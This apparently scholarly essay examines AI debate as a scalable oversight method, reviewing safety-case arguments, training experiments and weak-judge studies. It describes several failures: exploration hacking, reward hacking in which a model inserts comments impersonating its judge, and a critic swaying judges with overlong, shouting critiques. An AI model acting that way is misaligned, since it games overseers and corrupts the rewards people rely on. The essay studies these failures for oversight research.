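### From an honest equilibrium to an honest model

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what would have to be true for an honest equilibrium to produce an honest model. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. They define honesty as giving correct answers, and their argument has four main claims.

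| Claim | Proposed support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium | Further training brings little improvement, and the models have not left better strategies untried | Nobody knows how to guarantee the second part |
| In such an equilibrium, few answers are wrong | Debate gives nearly the same answers as a much more expensive process, whose answers are mostly true | People may make systematic errors |
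| The error rate stays low when the company uses the agent | Debate training continues during use | Training corrects errors only after they happen |
| A few errors cannot cause a disaster | The agent works in an isolated data centre, which the company resets after each task | The argument doesn't cover uses where one error could be disastrous |

The first claim concerns the players' whole policies, so one well-played debate is little evidence for it. Buhl and colleagues divide it into three parts. There must be a pair of models with realistic computing power that plays an approximate equilibrium, training must converge, and the point it converges to must be an approximate *global* equilibrium. At a local equilibrium, no small change to either model improves that model's results, but a very different strategy still might.

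A proof could establish the first step, and diminishing returns from training are evidence for the second. The third is much harder to support. Buhl and colleagues point out that an algorithm can quickly find the equilibrium of a Stackelberg game small enough to write out as a table. But a debate in ordinary language is far too large to write out this way, and they acknowledge that the result leaves a lot of uncertainty about the usual training methods.

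Buhl and colleagues think the most likely obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training won't reinforce them. They call this view mostly a hunch and leave the space for evidence blank. For example, Bob might never use a particular kind of counterargument. Alice could then win with false answers that Bob could have refuted, and the rewards would not reveal this. One possible check is to freeze Alice and train Bob further against her. If her reward drops sharply, the earlier play was not an equilibrium.

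The second claim also compares debate with something nobody can compute, a procedure $M$ of the kind that Hilton and Irving discuss. $M$ breaks a question down in every possible way, follows every branch to the end, and consults simulated human judges there. Buhl and colleagues use $M$ because they can't check the model's answers against the truth directly. They then have to argue that $M$ itself is mostly right, and they describe several ways it might fail. An argument could use a word in different senses in different sub-claims, and judges who see only the ends of branches wouldn't notice. Some truths may also be hard to defend step by step, such as a researcher's judgment, from many projects, about which experiments are worth running.

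It would defeat the purpose of the safety case if someone with a constitutive view defined correct answers as whatever $M$ outputs and skipped the argument that $M$ is right. A company that relies on a false experimental result suffers the same harm even if a definition counts the result as correct.

Buhl and colleagues say that nobody can yet make a strong argument along these lines. Their sketch is useful mainly because it distinguishes the trained model's answer, the answer an ideal version of the process would produce, and the true answer. Experiments on debate usually compare the trained model's answer with the true one.

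### Training a prover and an estimator

The sketch was about prover-estimator debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play it. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover defended one of the answers, and at the end of the debate a larger model, acting as the oracle, ruled on the last sub-claim. The prover and estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

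The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% throughout training. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its strategy barely changed. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, though the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims were mostly unrelated, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it had access to the passage.

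Guan and Hou report in their abstract that the agents converged to degenerate strategies or collapsed into "non-informative equilibria", but their measurements seem to support only the weaker conclusion that neither model learned to play the game. The prover's strategy hardly changed, so it hadn't learned to exploit the other model. The estimator could have scored better by reading the passage, even if the prover's strategy stayed the same, so the two models weren't in an equilibrium.

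The game also differed from the one in the theorems. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the estimator's payoff is the negative of the prover's. Guan and Hou instead trained the estimator to match the oracle's verdicts on the sub-claims. They say their results don't refute prover-estimator debate, and they attribute the failure to a mismatch between the debate's incentives and what the training algorithm can learn. They may be right, but the models were also small and the debates shallow, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these caused the failure.

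### Training with a critic

A larger experiment at Google DeepMind had more success with a simpler game. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. Reward hacking means earning more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

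One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model, which the researchers didn't train, then gave eight independent verdicts. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers compared this method to training Alice with the same judge but no Bob, and to rewarding her according to an answer key.

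| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on problems kept out of training |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. More importantly, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob, but without him it fell while her reward kept rising. Without Bob, she learned tricks such as inserting comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, almost all her solutions impersonated it.

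Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycles by matching Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Early in training, later versions did better against a fixed opponent. After about 40% of training, neither side improved consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycles. This is good evidence that training settled down, but the compared versions were only 5% of the training run apart, so the test could miss a longer cycle. It also couldn't rule out a local equilibrium that some untried strategy would break.

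The result didn't depend much on how Alice started, whereas in the consensus game different starting points can lead to different answers. When Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and the model reached about the same peak accuracy. They consider this a fairly mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is easier to overcome than a learned habit.

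#### Limiting what Bob can say

The game worked only because the researchers limited Bob's critiques to a maximum of 50 to 150 words, depending on the run. Without a limit, he swayed the judge with longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Alice's accuracy also collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper. Even with the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters to insist that her solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

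This matters for the definition as well as the training. If Bob can beat every solution, right or wrong, Alice gets nothing no matter what she says, so all her answers are equally good in equilibrium and the game doesn't define a correct one. Bob's success in training gives some reason to suspect that the game without a word limit is like this, but it doesn't prove it, because a better Alice might have found a defence.

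A word limit changes the rules, so it creates a different game, which may have a different equilibrium. The researchers had an answer key, so they could tell that the new game was better. They also recognise that a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton only require the equilibrium to make Alice's answer right, and they keep only her first answer after training. Bob doesn't have to be honest, and they compare him to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Irving and colleagues had hoped that both debaters would tell the truth in equilibrium.

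### What weak judges learn from a debate

Most experiments before 2026 tested whether debates help a judge, often without training the debaters. In a common design, described in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't, and they can show the judge verified quotations. Khan and colleagues used a hidden text of this kind in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that the judges did even better when the debaters were more persuasive.

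The last result is encouraging for the definition because it suggests that better play brings the verdict closer to the truth. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later found a similar effect from training. But hiding a text from the judge makes the task unusual. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested tasks with no hidden text, where the judge was just a weaker model. On those tasks, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

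Part of the explanation may be that a critic is useful only if it has information the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate reliably helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) found that the judge also has to be above a certain level of ability.

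Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people as well as models. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a more specific claim, with three short turns each. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, but the fall was not statistically significant.

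#### Resolving a disagreement together

The debaters in these experiments usually have to defend a fixed answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compares this with a procedure that lets them change their minds. Two strong models look for the premise or step that causes their disagreement. After each exchange, either model can keep its answer or adopt the other's, for up to five turns. The researchers used 620 difficult questions, mostly scientific, that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly.

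| What the weak judge sees | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models, without interaction | 57.0% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

Debate did worse than showing the judge both models' separate arguments. But the models had no training in debate, so this is weak evidence about the debate's equilibrium. The judge also deserves limited credit for the 62.1% accuracy, because the models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge in the experiment's main check accepted their joint answer 605 times out of 607. Always using the better model's answer would have been right 64.6% of the time.

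The collaborative procedure has a different weakness from debate. Both models can settle on the wrong answer, which the researchers call an agreement trap, and neither then has an incentive to point out the error. The players in the consensus game can get stuck in the same way. The researchers also assume that the models cooperate in good faith, whereas debate is supposed to work even when they don't. The procedure's advantage over debate disappeared with stronger judges, who did about three percentage points better with debate.

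### Bad players and bad games

When a false answer wins a debate, either the honest side played badly or no honest strategy could have won. Bad play counts against the debaters or the method that trained them, and only the second case counts against the game as a definition. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people still gave wrong answers about 42% of the time after the debate. A better honest debater might have convinced some of them, and a better dishonest one might have misled some of those who answered correctly.

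To separate the two cases, we need to know how much either side could have gained by playing differently. For any strategies $a$ and $b$ in a zero-sum game, the value $v$ satisfies

$$\min_{b'} u_A(a, b') \;\le\; v \;\le\; \max_{a'} u_A(a', b).$$

The left side is the payoff that Alice's strategy $a$ guarantees her whatever Bob plays, and the right side is the most she could get against Bob's strategy $b$. They are equal exactly when $a$ and $b$ form an equilibrium.

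Even poor play can sometimes settle the answer. If Alice has to argue for yes and Bob for no, and the judge's rule involves no chance, the game's value can only be 0 or 1. An Alice who was sure to win at least 1% of the time against every possible Bob would therefore prove that the equilibrium answer is yes. But researchers can test her only against the opponents they have. A Bob who always beats her would show that her strategy guarantees nothing, and such a Bob may exist even if researchers haven't found him.

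#### Solving a small sample of the game

The research group Arcadia Alignment came closer to computing an equilibrium in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each of 28 questions in programming, formal mathematics and visual puzzles, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker judge then gave the probability $J(s, c)$ that solution $s$ was correct after reading critique $c$. Under best play within this sample, the critic picks the most damaging critique of each solution, and the proposer picks the solution that survives best:

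$$\max_{s}\; \min_{c}\; J(s, c).$$

Another round, with 20 rebuttals to every critique, brought the total to about 52,500 model calls and \$500 for a single question. Even this covers only a tiny fraction of what the players could have said.

In the main results, each player approximated best play by drawing ten options at random from its sample, with repeats allowed, and taking the best. This method chooses the top option out of 50 only about 18% of the time, since $1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$. On the programming problems, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest without any critique made accuracy worse, and adding a critic corrected this. But choosing stronger critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy on average. A rebuttal round helped in two of the three subjects and did harm in formal mathematics.

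So far, the benefit comes from having a critic at all, and there is no sign that it depends on the critic playing close to its best. Arcadia Alignment suggests the questions may have been too easy, or the pressure on the proposer too weak, for stronger critiques to matter. If that explanation is wrong, the equilibrium would explain little of debate's practical success.

#### Why the experiments need an answer key

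Training trends can also be evidence about a game whose equilibrium nobody can compute. In the DeepMind experiment without Bob, Alice was trained only to satisfy the judge. As training went on, she satisfied the judge more often but solved fewer problems. This suggests that the equilibrium of that one-player game gives bad answers and that more training would not have helped. The researchers saw no such decline with Bob and a word limit, which is mildly encouraging for that game.

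Both conclusions depend on the answer key. The MNIST experiment likewise relied on labels, and Kirchner and colleagues studied legibility using school mathematics problems with known answers. Without a standard of truth independent of the game, nobody could have noticed that Alice's accuracy was falling, because her reward was still rising.

On the constitutive reading, the correct answer is whatever wins under best play before the judge. An Alice who wins more often is then getting closer to correct answers, even when she wins by impersonating the judge, so there would have been no problem to notice. Experiments could still show that a model had not reached the equilibrium, but they could not show that the equilibrium answer was false, which makes the definition's success meaningless, at least for questions like these.

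When a question has no independent answer, such as where to go on vacation, nobody can check a trained model against an answer key. A defender could again say that the equilibrium defines the correct answer to such questions, but the only evidence that the model had found that answer would be that nobody had yet trained an opponent to beat it.

For questions without an answer key, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training a model with a weak judge and then testing its answers with a stronger judge that took no part in the training. On the tracking reading, this makes sense if the stronger judge is more often right. On the constitutive reading, the two judges define different games, so neither would be wrong if they disagreed.
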